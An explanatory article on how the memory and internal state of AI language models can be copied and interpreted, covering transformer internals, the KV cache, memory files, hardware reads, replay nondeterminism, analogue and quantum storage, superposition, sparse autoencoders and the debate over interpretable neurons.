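# Reading the memory and internal state of artificial minds without destroying them

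## What there is to read, and what counts as damage

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers. Training sets some of these numbers, called weights or parameters, which hold what the network has learned. The network recomputes others, called activations, for each input, and these hold what it is processing at that moment. Reading such a system means using these numbers, and not only its answers, to work out what it has stored or is processing.

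Researchers call this work interpretability. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) argue in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* that it shares a problem with the older field of neuroscience, which is to explain how activity spread over many small parts produces complex behaviour. Anyone with access to a digital network can copy every number in it without harming the original, but working out what the numbers mean is hard. With a brain, even getting the data out is hard, because harmless scans blur many neurons together and mapping the full wiring destroys the tissue.

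### A transformer in outline

The networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, and nearly all of them use a design called the transformer. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. Software picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

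At each token position, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Claude models, describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, the list encodes little more than which token is at that position. By the last layer, multiplying the list by one fixed matrix gives the scores for the next token.

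The layers in between each do two things. First comes attention, which moves information from one position to another. As *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains, each of a layer's attention heads reads the residual streams at the current and earlier positions, works out how much weight to give each of them, and adds what it gathers to the current stream. Then a feed-forward block (MLP) processes the current position alone. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) gives the two steps as equations, which in slightly simplified form are:

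zᵢ ← zᵢ + Σₕ Hₕ(zᵢ; z₁, …, zᵢ)

zᵢ ← zᵢ + MLP(zᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the residual stream at position i and Hₕ is one attention head. Both steps add to the stream, so a much later layer can still use what an early layer wrote. The weights are the numbers inside H and MLP, and in the tables that turn tokens into numbers at the input and numbers into scores at the output. The z's are activations, which change with the input, while the weights stay the same for every user and every sentence.

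An attention head turns the stream at each position into two shorter lists of numbers, called a key and a value. It compares the key with the current position and passes the value forward in proportion to the match. Each position uses information only from itself and earlier positions, so later tokens never change the keys and values of earlier ones. Software therefore stores these in the KV cache instead of recomputing them for each new token. OpenAI notes in its developer documentation that this cache holds arrays of numbers, not the tokens themselves.

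### Four places where an agent keeps information

An agent is a language model that can use tools and work through many steps. It has four stores of information, which differ greatly in how long they last.

- The weights last as long as someone keeps the file. Ordinary use leaves them alone. As Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Meets Brain*, note, parameters freeze when training ends, so by themselves they contain nothing about later events.
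- The activations last for one forward pass. Once the model has produced its next token, software normally discards them, apart from the keys and values.
- The KV cache lasts as long as a conversation is active, and on a commercial server a little longer. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives a default of five minutes, which starts again with each use, and an option of one hour. For its recent models OpenAI sets a minimum of 30 minutes, or 12 hours at a higher price, and may keep entries beyond that.
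- Notes and databases outside the network last until someone deletes them.

Surveys of the field use different categories. Liang and colleagues count three kinds of memory, with the KV cache as the main carrier of "working memory", while *Learning to Remember* (2026) groups activations and the KV cache with changes to the weights. Separating activations from the cache is useful here because someone who arrives a minute late will find the cache but not the activations.

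Engineers can also change these lifetimes. *KEEP* (2026), a memory system for agents that plan physical tasks, saves keys and values in ordinary computer memory and loads the relevant ones when the agent needs them. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes designs, including Titans, that update some of their parameters while running. A copy of such a system's weights made on Monday may no longer match the system on Friday.

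### One allergy, followed through all four

Suppose a user mentions, while asking for something else, that penicillin gives them a rash. As the model processes the sentence, the activations at those positions encode something about a drug and a bad reaction. These activations are discarded almost at once, but the keys and values derived from them stay in the cache. When the user later asks what to take for a sinus infection, attention can use those keys and values without any change to the model's weights.

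Such a remark can be lost when the cache is compressed. The cache grows with every turn, and on a phone or laptop, software has to drop part of it. In *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) built 100 conversations of thirty rounds, each with two facts of this kind mentioned in passing, and asked about them at the end. With the full cache, the model recalled the facts 97% of the time. When the cache was compressed to a fifth of its size, recall fell to between 0 and 1% with all five methods tested, and none of them had kept any block of the cache that held the fact. Earlier tests had given much better results because they compressed the conversation with the final question already in it, so the software could select the parts relevant to that question. When the question was left out, the best method had to keep 60% of the cache to reach 80% recall. Someone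 reading the cache may therefore find no record of an allergy that the user did disclose.

A memory file avoids this. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model requests that a file be created or changed, the developer's application carries out the request, and the text stays in a directory between sessions. In a later conversation, the model requests the directory's contents and the application returns them. The allergy is then a string of tokens again and passes through activations and cache like the rest of the prompt. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that each session with the company's coding agent begins with a fresh context, so the allergy would be lost without some such arrangement. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it.

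Information about the allergy can enter the weights only if a company trains a model on it. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models when the user leaves the relevant setting on. Training makes small adjustments to an enormous number of weights. Nothing in the resulting file resembles the sentence about penicillin, and one remark among billions may well leave no trace that anyone could recover. Deleting the memory file will not remove any trace it does leave in the weights.

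### Why the memory file is the easy case, and what it leaves open

The memory file is text, so a developer can open and read it without having to interpret an array of numbers. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* lets developers export the files of agents that run on Anthropic's service. A readable record may still be incomplete. ChatGPT shows its users a high-level summary of its memory, and OpenAI warns that the summary can omit details.

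Even a complete file would not show what the model will do with a fact stored in it. Li, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Keep It InMind* with 125 pairs of questions. One question in each pair asks for a stored fact outright, such as what the user is allergic to. The other depends on the fact without mentioning it: the user has a tree-nut allergy and wants a recipe for macarons, which contain almond flour. Six memory systems answered up to 100% of the direct questions correctly, but at most 14.4% of the indirect ones. These systems search for notes that resemble the request, and a note about a nut allergy does not resemble a request for macarons. When the experimenters gave the model the fact directly, it answered 84.0% of the indirect questions correctly, so it usually had the other knowledge it needed, such as that macarons contain almonds. With a single file of at most 200 lines,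 which it saw in full before every question, it scored 68.8%. GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, both gave the answers and graded them, so the absolute figures deserve some caution, but the gap between 14.4% and 84.0% is too wide for that to explain.

A system can also fail to act on a fact that is available to it. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) ran paired tests of 16 systems on 1,000 user preferences. Even the best systems acted on no more than about two-thirds of the preferences they could state when asked, and systems did worst on preferences about health and therapy. In the harder episodes of *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents acted on the correct fact 30 of the 55 times it was in their prompt.

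By contrast, Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, found that most failures in their experiments arose because the search did not find the right note, and fewer because the model misused it. The two results are compatible, because Li and colleagues class the benchmark used, LoCoMo, as a test of direct recall, where a model has little opportunity to hold a fact and overlook its relevance. Commercial systems are also improving. The Decoder reports OpenAI's own 2026 figures for ChatGPT as 82.8% for retrieving facts and 71.3% for following preferences, up from 41.5% and 31.4% in 2024. Whichever step fails, someone who opens the file and finds a note about an allergy knows what the system stores, but cannot yet predict whether it will take the allergy into account when it suggests a recipe.

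### Copying, decoding, checking

A full reading has three steps. Copying gets the numbers out of the machine. Decoding turns them into a statement about their content, such as "this user is allergic to penicillin". Checking tests whether that statement is true of the system. A memory file is trivial to copy and needs no decoding, but it still has to be checked.

Most of the work in reading activations, cache and weights is decoding them. Networks store more concepts than they have neurons, as overlapping patterns, so there is no table of what each number stands for. Decoding can also go wrong without any outward sign, because a tool that always produces fluent text will do so even when the numbers don't support it. Even when a tool correctly identifies information in the activations, that information doesn't explain the network's behaviour if no later layer uses it.

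Researchers check for this mainly with interventions, which change internal numbers during a run to see how the output changes. One common form is patching. The glossary of *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes a version in which researchers take the outputs of certain attention heads from a run on one text and insert them into a run on a slightly different text. In the allergy case, the two texts might be identical except that one names penicillin and the other ibuprofen. If inserting the ibuprofen numbers into the penicillin run makes the assistant warn against ibuprofen, those numbers carried the name of the drug. If the answer stays the same, the conclusion is weaker, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

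Interventions can be narrower than this. *Verbalizable Representations* swaps only the parts of an activation that correspond to two particular words and leaves the rest unchanged.

### Three kinds of damage

Reading a system can destroy the physical material that holds it, as when anatomists cut a brain into thin slices to map its wiring. It can also disturb the running process, so that the system does something it would not otherwise have done, or alter the system permanently. A reading is non-destructive if the system still exists afterward and works as it did before, so a temporary disturbance is allowed.

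Patching deliberately changes a model's activations during a run but leaves its weights alone, so the experimenter can get the original behaviour back by starting again from the same input and cache. If the experimenter works on a copy, which isn't possible with a brain, the user's conversation is unaffected.

Interventions can have lasting effects when an agent can write to persistent storage. If an intervention leads a live agent to record a false allergy in its memory file, the false note remains long after the altered activations are gone. Even a plain question can leave a trace. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that builds ChatGPT's memories from past chats, which could include a chat where someone only asked about allergies. Further training changes the weights, so restoring the old system requires a saved copy of the old weights.

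### The rough counterparts in a brain

Synapses, the connections between neurons, correspond roughly to weights: learning changes their strength, and the changes persist. Neural activity corresponds to activations. Neuroscientists call the physical trace of a particular memory an engram, and the closest equivalent in a network would be the weight changes from training on the allergy. External notes correspond to a notebook. The KV cache has no good counterpart, since a person does not hold an exact record of every word of the last hour's conversation, though Liang and colleagues treat it as working memory.

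The parallel with brains is weakest on the question of damage. Ordinary use does not change a language model's weights. In a brain, as Liang and colleagues summarise the research, recalling an event opens a period in which the memory trace can strengthen, weaken or take in new content, so asking a person to remember can change the memory. They also report that brains hold short-term information partly in sustained activity and partly in the strength of synapses, so the clean split between weights and activations does not carry over. Brain regions also send signals back and forth in loops, whereas within one forward pass a transformer's information moves only from earlier layers to later ones.

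Biologists have mapped every neuron and connection of the tiny worm *C. elegans*, but He and colleagues note that the map alone was not enough to explain how the worm's nervous system produces its behaviour. A complete map of an artificial mind's parts and connections does not seem to be enough to explain its behaviour either.

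## Getting the numbers out of the hardware

While a language model runs, its weights, activations and KV cache sit mostly in dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), which laptops also use. Reading values from DRAM erases them, but the chip immediately writes them back, so software never has to deal with the loss.

### Reading a memory chip

A DRAM cell stores one bit as electric charge on a tiny capacitor, with a transistor as its switch. Before a read, the chip sets a long wire called the bitline to half the supply voltage. The switch then connects the capacitor to the wire, and charge flows until their voltages match. Because the wire is so much larger than the cell, its voltage moves only slightly, up for a 1 and down for a 0. The cell no longer holds a clear value. An amplifier detects which way the wire's voltage moved and drives both wire and cell to full voltage or to zero. Olgun, Tuğrul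 and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding RowHammer Under Reduced Refresh Latency* that sensing and restoring a row of cells takes 32 to 35 billionths of a second.

The write-back is exact because a bit has only two possible values. The amplifier only has to detect whether the wire's voltage is above or below the midpoint, so small errors disappear. Chips depend on this even when nobody is copying anything, because charge leaks out of the capacitors and the memory controller has to read and rewrite every row at least once every 64 milliseconds in DDR4 memory and every 32 milliseconds in DDR5. A model stored in DDR5 for an hour is read and rewritten more than 100,000 times.

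Reading can still corrupt data if someone opens the same row over and over, because the rows next to it lose charge until some of their bits flip. This is called RowHammer, and it has become easier as cells have shrunk. Olgun and colleagues cite 69,200 activations to flip a bit in a chip from 2013 and 4,800 in one from 2020. Attackers use RowHammer to alter data they have no permission to write. An ordinary copy opens each row only a few times, and a checksum, a short number computed from the whole file, will show whether the copy matches the original.

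### How much there is to copy

Take a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in the residual stream at each token position. Meta's 70B model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has these dimensions. At two bytes per number, the weights take 70 billion × 2 = 140 GB. One snapshot of the residual stream per layer takes:

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.3 MB per token

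This leaves out the numbers inside the feed-forward blocks. There are 28,672 per layer, and including them would add 4.6 MB per token.

The KV cache is smaller. Each layer has 8 key-value heads, and Topcu, Cim and colleagues (2026), in *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment*, give the size of a head in this architecture as 128 numbers. Every head stores one key and one value, hence the first 2 in this calculation:

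2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB per token

*KV-LTM* (2026) arrives at the same figure. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives a cache size of 41.9 GB for a conversation of 128,000 tokens, about the longest that the Llama 3.1 version accepts.

| What to copy | Per token | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The text itself | about 4 bytes | 0.5 MB |
| KV cache | 0.33 MB | 41.9 GB |
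| Residual stream, one snapshot per layer | 1.31 MB | 168 GB |
| Weights | does not depend on length | 140 GB |

The weights and a full cache together come to 182 GB, which fits on a cheap external drive. A complete record of the residual stream for one very long conversation takes more space than the model.

The amount of data to copy is different in other designs. *Minima-KV* (2026) describes Qwen3.6-27B, in which only 16 of the 64 layers store keys and values for each token, reducing the cache to 65,536 bytes per token. The other 48 layers keep a state whose size stays the same however long the conversation gets, and a full copy has to include that state too. The timing of the copy also matters, because a fixed-size state has to fold new tokens into the same space as the old ones, whereas an ordinary KV cache still has a separate entry for the tenth token after a hundred thousand more.

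Large models are also spread over several chips. Topcu and colleagues note that Llama 3.1 405B needs about 405 GB even at one byte per weight, more than a single top-end GPU can hold. Engineers either split each layer across chips or put different layers on different chips. Someone copying the running state has to collect the pieces and know how they fit together, which is tedious but doesn't harm the model.

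All of this requires access to the machines. A company can do it with its own model, and anyone can do it with a model whose weights are public, but a customer of a commercial service normally receives only text.

### Saving, forking and replaying a run

Engineers call a saved copy of the weights a checkpoint. To save a conversation in progress, they also need the tokens so far, the KV cache and the sampling settings, including the state of the random number generator that helps pick each token. They can then stop the run and resume it later on another machine. *KV-LTM* treats saved caches as a possible long-term memory for personal assistants.

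Forking a run means continuing it in two ways from the same point. This doesn't require copying the whole cache. *vToken* (2026) explains that PagedAttention, a widely used method, divides the cache into blocks, typically of 16 tokens, and keeps a table of where each block is. Two branches can point to the same blocks for their shared beginning and store only what follows separately. Later tokens never change earlier keys and values, so neither branch affects the other, and an investigator can question one while the user's conversation continues in the other.

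Activations are harder to get, because the software discards them. An engineer can record them during the run by adding code that copies them out at chosen layers. Otherwise the engineer has to replay the run by feeding the finished transcript back through the same weights and recording the activations then. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that replaying often handles three to five times as many tokens per second as generating, because the model can process all positions of a known text in parallel. An engineer can therefore store half a megabyte of text and a copy of the weights instead of 168 GB of recorded activations, provided the transcript is complete, including any hidden instructions and tool results.

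### Why a replay may not match

The activations from a replay are usually very close to the originals, but often not identical. Computers store these numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the computer rounds 0.1 + 10²⁰ to 10²⁰, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, shows how this can change a model's output. The company ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times through a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The software always chose the highest-scoring token, so there was no deliberate randomness, but the runs still produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as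 "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

Researchers disagreed about why the order of addition changed. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributed the changes to the scheduling of parallel threads on the GPU. Thinking Machines objected that a normal forward pass contains no operation whose result depends on which thread finishes first, and that the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a GPU, gave the same bits each time. The company attributed the changes to batching instead. A server processes several users' requests together, the number varies with demand, and the software divides up its sums differently depending on the batch size. When the company rewrote the relevant routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 texts came out the same. This is strong evidence that batching is the main cause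 on a fixed machine, and *LLM-42* (2026) gives the same explanation.

Changing the machine adds further differences. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models on two types of GPU, with two or four GPUs at a time and three batch sizes. In the usual 16-bit format, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across these set-ups. In 32-bit arithmetic the variation almost disappeared. Tiny rounding errors can change which token the model picks, because two tokens are sometimes nearly tied. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% in another. Once one token differs, the model computes all later tokens from different input.

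This is why it is important to replay the transcript when reading activations, rather than generate the answer again. With the text fixed, a near-tie between tokens can't change what follows, so only the rounding differences remain. Karvonen and colleagues compared compressed samples of activations from different runs and found that two output tokens were enough to distinguish the correct model almost perfectly from a version with its weights rounded to four bits. The differences between ordinary replays must therefore be small compared with the effect of rounding the weights, which is a common way to shrink a model. Some large models are less predictable because they send each token through only a few of many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and the choice of experts can depend on other users' requests in the same batch.

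A matching replay shows that this model produces these activations when given this text. It doesn't show that the model wrote the text, since a model can process a forged transcript just as well. Karvonen and colleagues make this point about earlier methods of this kind.

Exact replay is possible but slower. In Thinking Machines' test, a job that took 26 seconds with standard software took 42 with the faster of its two deterministic versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes bringing the approach to SGLang, another program for serving models, where reuse of cached prefixes was a second source of variation. Replay is exact only with the same software on the same type of hardware. Anyone who needs the original numbers under other conditions has to save them while the model runs.

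### Weights that are not digits

Some chips store a weight as a physical quantity, such as the conductance of a memristor, a component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. Applying a voltage to a memristor produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and when many memristors share a wire, their currents add up. An array of them can therefore do a network layer's multiplications and additions where the weights are stored, which saves the energy of moving the weights to a processor.

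Copying such a weight requires measuring it, but the measurement has limited precision, and the voltage may shift the value a little. Writing the value back, as DRAM does, doesn't fix this, because the weight could have been anything within a range and the measurement is only approximate.

How much a read disturbs the device depends on the design. *Emerging Nonvolatile Memories for Machine Learning* (2023) compares several types of device that store a bit as a lasting electric polarisation in a ferroelectric material. Ferroelectric RAM is read by trying to switch the polarisation, which destroys the stored bit. Ferroelectric transistors avoid this. *The Landscape of Compute-near-memory and Compute-in-memory* (2024) explains that they have separate paths for reading and writing, and that a read only measures the current through the transistor.

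A read that counts as non-destructive may still cause harm when repeated many times. *Reliability of Capacitive Read in Arrays of Ferroelectric Capacitors* (2025) simulated a memory that senses a capacitor's state without deliberately switching it. Raising the read voltage at first made the reads more reliable, but each read also switched a little of the material, and these changes accumulated. An attacker who raised the voltage could cause errors that appear only after a certain number of reads.

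Even if someone measures every weight perfectly, the copy may not work on another chip, because no two analogue devices are manufactured exactly alike. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) notes that a network trained on such a chip can learn to work around that chip's peculiarities, which makes its weights specific to that chip. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, named this "mortal computation" in 2022. He writes, as quoted in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024), that the learned computation "dies with the hardware", whereas ordinary software and weights can run on any suitable machine. *Mortal Computation* (2023) extends the idea into a theory of systems that act to preserve themselves.

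Mortal knowledge can in principle be read. With precise enough measurements of the weights and of each component's quirks, an engineer could simulate the whole chip on a digital computer. Training a second network to give the same answers is easier, but it copies the behaviour without recovering the stored values.

So far the problem hardly arises for AI. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) describes mainstream deep learning as running on hardware built for dense matrix multiplication, such as Google's tensor processing units, and the assistants in wide use in 2026 run on such digital chips. Analogue chips exist, but on a much smaller scale. One that IBM presented in 2023 for speech recognition had about 35 million analogue memory devices. Even with only one device per weight, a 70-billion-parameter model would need about 2,000 of these chips. The brain is the large working example of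 mortal computation, and fully mapping its wiring requires slicing up the tissue.

### A state that nobody can copy

With quantum hardware, the obstacle is a law of physics. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of the states 0 and 1, which physicists write as α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. The numbers α and β determine how likely each result is when someone measures the qubit. A measurement returns only a 0 or a 1 and puts the qubit in the corresponding state, so the original α and β are lost.

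One might hope to copy the qubit first and measure the copies. The no-cloning theorem rules this out for an unknown state. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Quantum Cloning Machines and the Applications*, give a short proof. Suppose a machine could copy any state onto a blank qubit. It would then have to copy the two basic states correctly:

|0⟩|blank⟩ → |0⟩|0⟩

|1⟩|blank⟩ → |1⟩|1⟩

Quantum mechanics is linear, which means that the machine's effect on a combination is the same combination of its effects on the parts. Its output for α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ therefore has to be:

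α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩

But two independent copies of the state would be:

(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩) = α²|0⟩|0⟩ + αβ|0⟩|1⟩ + αβ|1⟩|0⟩ + β²|1⟩|1⟩

The machine's output lacks the two middle terms, so the expressions agree only if α or β is zero. A machine that copies plain 0s and 1s therefore fails on every true combination of them. Adding working parts to the machine doesn't help, because the middle terms are still missing.

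In *Entanglement, Nonlocality, Superluminal Signaling and Cloning* (2013), Giancarlo Ghirardi recounts finding this argument as a referee, while looking for the mistake in a proposal for faster-than-light signalling. William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek, and separately Dennis Dieks, published it about a year and a half later.

The theorem doesn't stop anyone from copying ordinary data, even though memory chips also obey quantum mechanics. *Biologic* uses the example of DNA, where two molecules count as copies although their exact quantum states differ. Likewise, two chips hold the same weights as long as the same cells in each hold a 1. The theorem also allows imperfect copies, and it allows someone who already knows α and β to prepare the same state again.

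None of the assistants in wide use in 2026 keeps its weights or running state in qubits, although quantum processors as large as IBM's 1,121-qubit Condor have existed since 2023. Even in experimental quantum neural networks, training typically adjusts the settings of the operations applied to the qubits. Those settings are ordinary numbers in an ordinary computer, and an engineer can copy them like any other weights. The no-cloning theorem, which rules out copying an unknown quantum state, applies only to the state of the qubits during a run.

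## How content is spread across the numbers

An exact copy of a model's activations contains thousands of numbers per token in every layer, and none has a label such as "penicillin". The obvious way to work out what a number represents is to watch it over many texts and note what makes it rise.

Researchers first tried this with neurons, the units inside a feed-forward block. A neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the residual stream. It then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by that activation and adds the result back to the stream. The 70-billion-parameter model discussed above has 28,672 neurons in each of its 80 layers, or about 2.3 million. That is a lot to label, but the bigger problem was that many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, in an image-recognition network called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of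 cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and a high activation in one doesn't show which of its meanings applies.

### Five features in two numbers

For several years the leading explanation was superposition, in which a network stores features as overlapping directions and so can hold more features than it has neurons. A feature is a concept or property that the network represents. A direction is easiest to picture with two neurons. Their activations give the coordinates of a point on a sheet of paper, and an arrow from the centre to that point shows the direction.

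Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes how two neurons could represent five features, instead of one each. Five arrows of length 1, labelled A to E, run from the centre of a regular pentagon to its corners, 72° apart, and each stands for one feature. To store A, the network sets the activations of its two neurons to the coordinates of arrow A. To test whether a feature is present, it multiplies each activation by the matching coordinate of that feature's arrow and adds the two products. When only one feature is on, the result is the cosine of the angle between its arrow and the arrow being tested: 1 for the feature itself, cos 72° = 0.31 for its two neighbours and cos 144° = −0.81 for the other two. When several features are on, their contributions add up.

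| Features on | Reading for A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A and B | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Suppose the network ignores every reading below 0.5. It then gets the first two cases right, but in the third it misses A and C and reads B as on when it is off. Astral Codex Ten gives an example of the same kind of error with words, in which "dog" and "heart" together might come out as "apple".

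How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each of the five is on in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide in about one input in a thousand. If each is on half the time, two or more coincide in about four inputs out of five, and the scheme is useless. Most concepts, such as penicillin, are rare and come up in very few sentences.

Larger networks have much more room for directions that barely overlap. Two random arrows of length 1 in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d. If we choose the axes so that the first arrow lies along one of them, the overlap is the second arrow's coordinate on that axis. The squares of the second arrow's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d. The typical overlap therefore falls from 0.71 in two dimensions to 0.011 in a residual stream of 8,192 numbers.

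When k features are on at once, their overlaps partly cancel, and the total interference is typically about √(k/d). Suppose this stream holds a million features in random directions and 100 of them are on at full strength. The interference is then about 0.11, and with the same threshold of 0.5, only about three of the million features would show up by mistake. With 1,000 features on, the interference rises to about 0.35, and about 76,000 would. A stream of 8,192 numbers can therefore hold far more than 8,192 features, as long as few are on at once.

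### Sparse autoencoders

If activations are sums of a few overlapping arrows, reading them requires finding the arrows. To do this, researchers train a second, smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder, on a large collection of activations from the model they want to read. They give it no information about what the text means.

It first turns an activation x, a list of d numbers, into a much longer list of feature strengths:

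fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ and bᵢ are learned numbers that determine when feature i switches on, and the maximum keeps its strength from going below zero. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the original from these strengths alone, using one learned arrow dᵢ for each feature:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Training adjusts all the learned numbers to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

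The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. The researchers choose λ, which sets the balance between an accurate reconstruction and a short list of features. They also fix the length of the arrows dᵢ, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty just by making the strengths tiny and the arrows huge.

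The pentagon shows why the penalty helps. An autoencoder could rebuild arrow A exactly by adding its neighbours B and E, each at strength 1.62, but the penalty would be 3.24λ, compared with only λ for using A itself. When features mostly occur alone, the dictionary with the lowest penalty is the original five arrows.

After training, people or another language model label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. In 2024 Anthropic did this with Claude 3 Sonnet, then its mid-sized model, using dictionaries of up to 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. *i am the golden gate bridge*, a commentary on the work, points out that such features respond across languages and to images as well as text, and that the bridge's arrow lies close to those for other San Francisco and Californian subjects. The arrows in a real network are therefore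 not random. Those of related features overlap more, which makes the features easier to confuse.

In the same project, the dictionaries' reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, which leaves up to 35% that no feature describes. Claude could list all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Failing to find a feature for a concept therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the concept.

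The features found also depend on the size of the dictionary. A single San Francisco feature in the dictionary with one million entries split into two in the dictionary with four million entries, and into eleven in the largest. No size is obviously correct, so the number of features depends partly on the autoencoder.

A related difficulty is that a model might use the same content both as a whole and in parts. Suppose it stores penicillin as the sum of arrows for "antibiotic", "made by a mould" and "common allergen". One later layer might use the whole sum, and another only the "common allergen" part. The penalty favours one entry for penicillin over three for its properties, so the dictionary could leave out "common allergen" even in sentences where an allergy matters.

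By 2025 such doubts had become common. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, argue that explanations built on learned features may partly reflect the researchers' choice of features and not only how the model works. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, question whether the data can single out one explanation, and note that autoencoders give plausible-looking results even for networks with random weights.

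The idea that features are directions may be too simple. It implies that a longer arrow means more of the same concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single arrow that steered a model toward four different tasks when added to its activations at four different lengths. Hewitt also found pairs of arrows that each steered toward one task but, when added together, steered toward an unrelated third. These results show that an arrow's label can be right at one strength and wrong at another, but Hewitt trained the arrows for this purpose, so they don't show that models normally store concepts this way.

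Even a perfect dictionary would not make the weights easy to read. Researchers can calculate from the weights how strongly each feature would act on each later one, but some of these connections are by-products of the features overlapping in a narrow residual stream. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) notes that many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. A strong connection between "penicillin" and another feature may therefore play no part in what the model does.

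### The dispute over single neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had moved away from neurons by mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the early evidence for superposition but now attributes most of it to a flawed network design and weak tools. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata found that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape common to both. After Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 on the same data with ordinary design improvements, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also readable. The smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general, but these did not combine unrelated things.

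Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, in which each neuron's positive and negative activations count as two separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 estimated that about 1.7% of neurons in an older model were interpretable.

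The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Readers could disagree about whether that is one job with an offshoot or two jobs. The figure also depends on how many weak activations the auditor includes. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata warns against treating the score as precise.

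Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), relies less on such judgements. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero in each forward pass, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents run experiments on individual neurons and write descriptions of them. Given only a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, but this test was easy because the comparison was with random text. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could undo. The researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

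Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the residual stream, using a tool called the J-lens to translate each addition into words. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by the texts that activate it, even though it adds the same word each time. An automatic description of those texts doesn't mention John. In the cases sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

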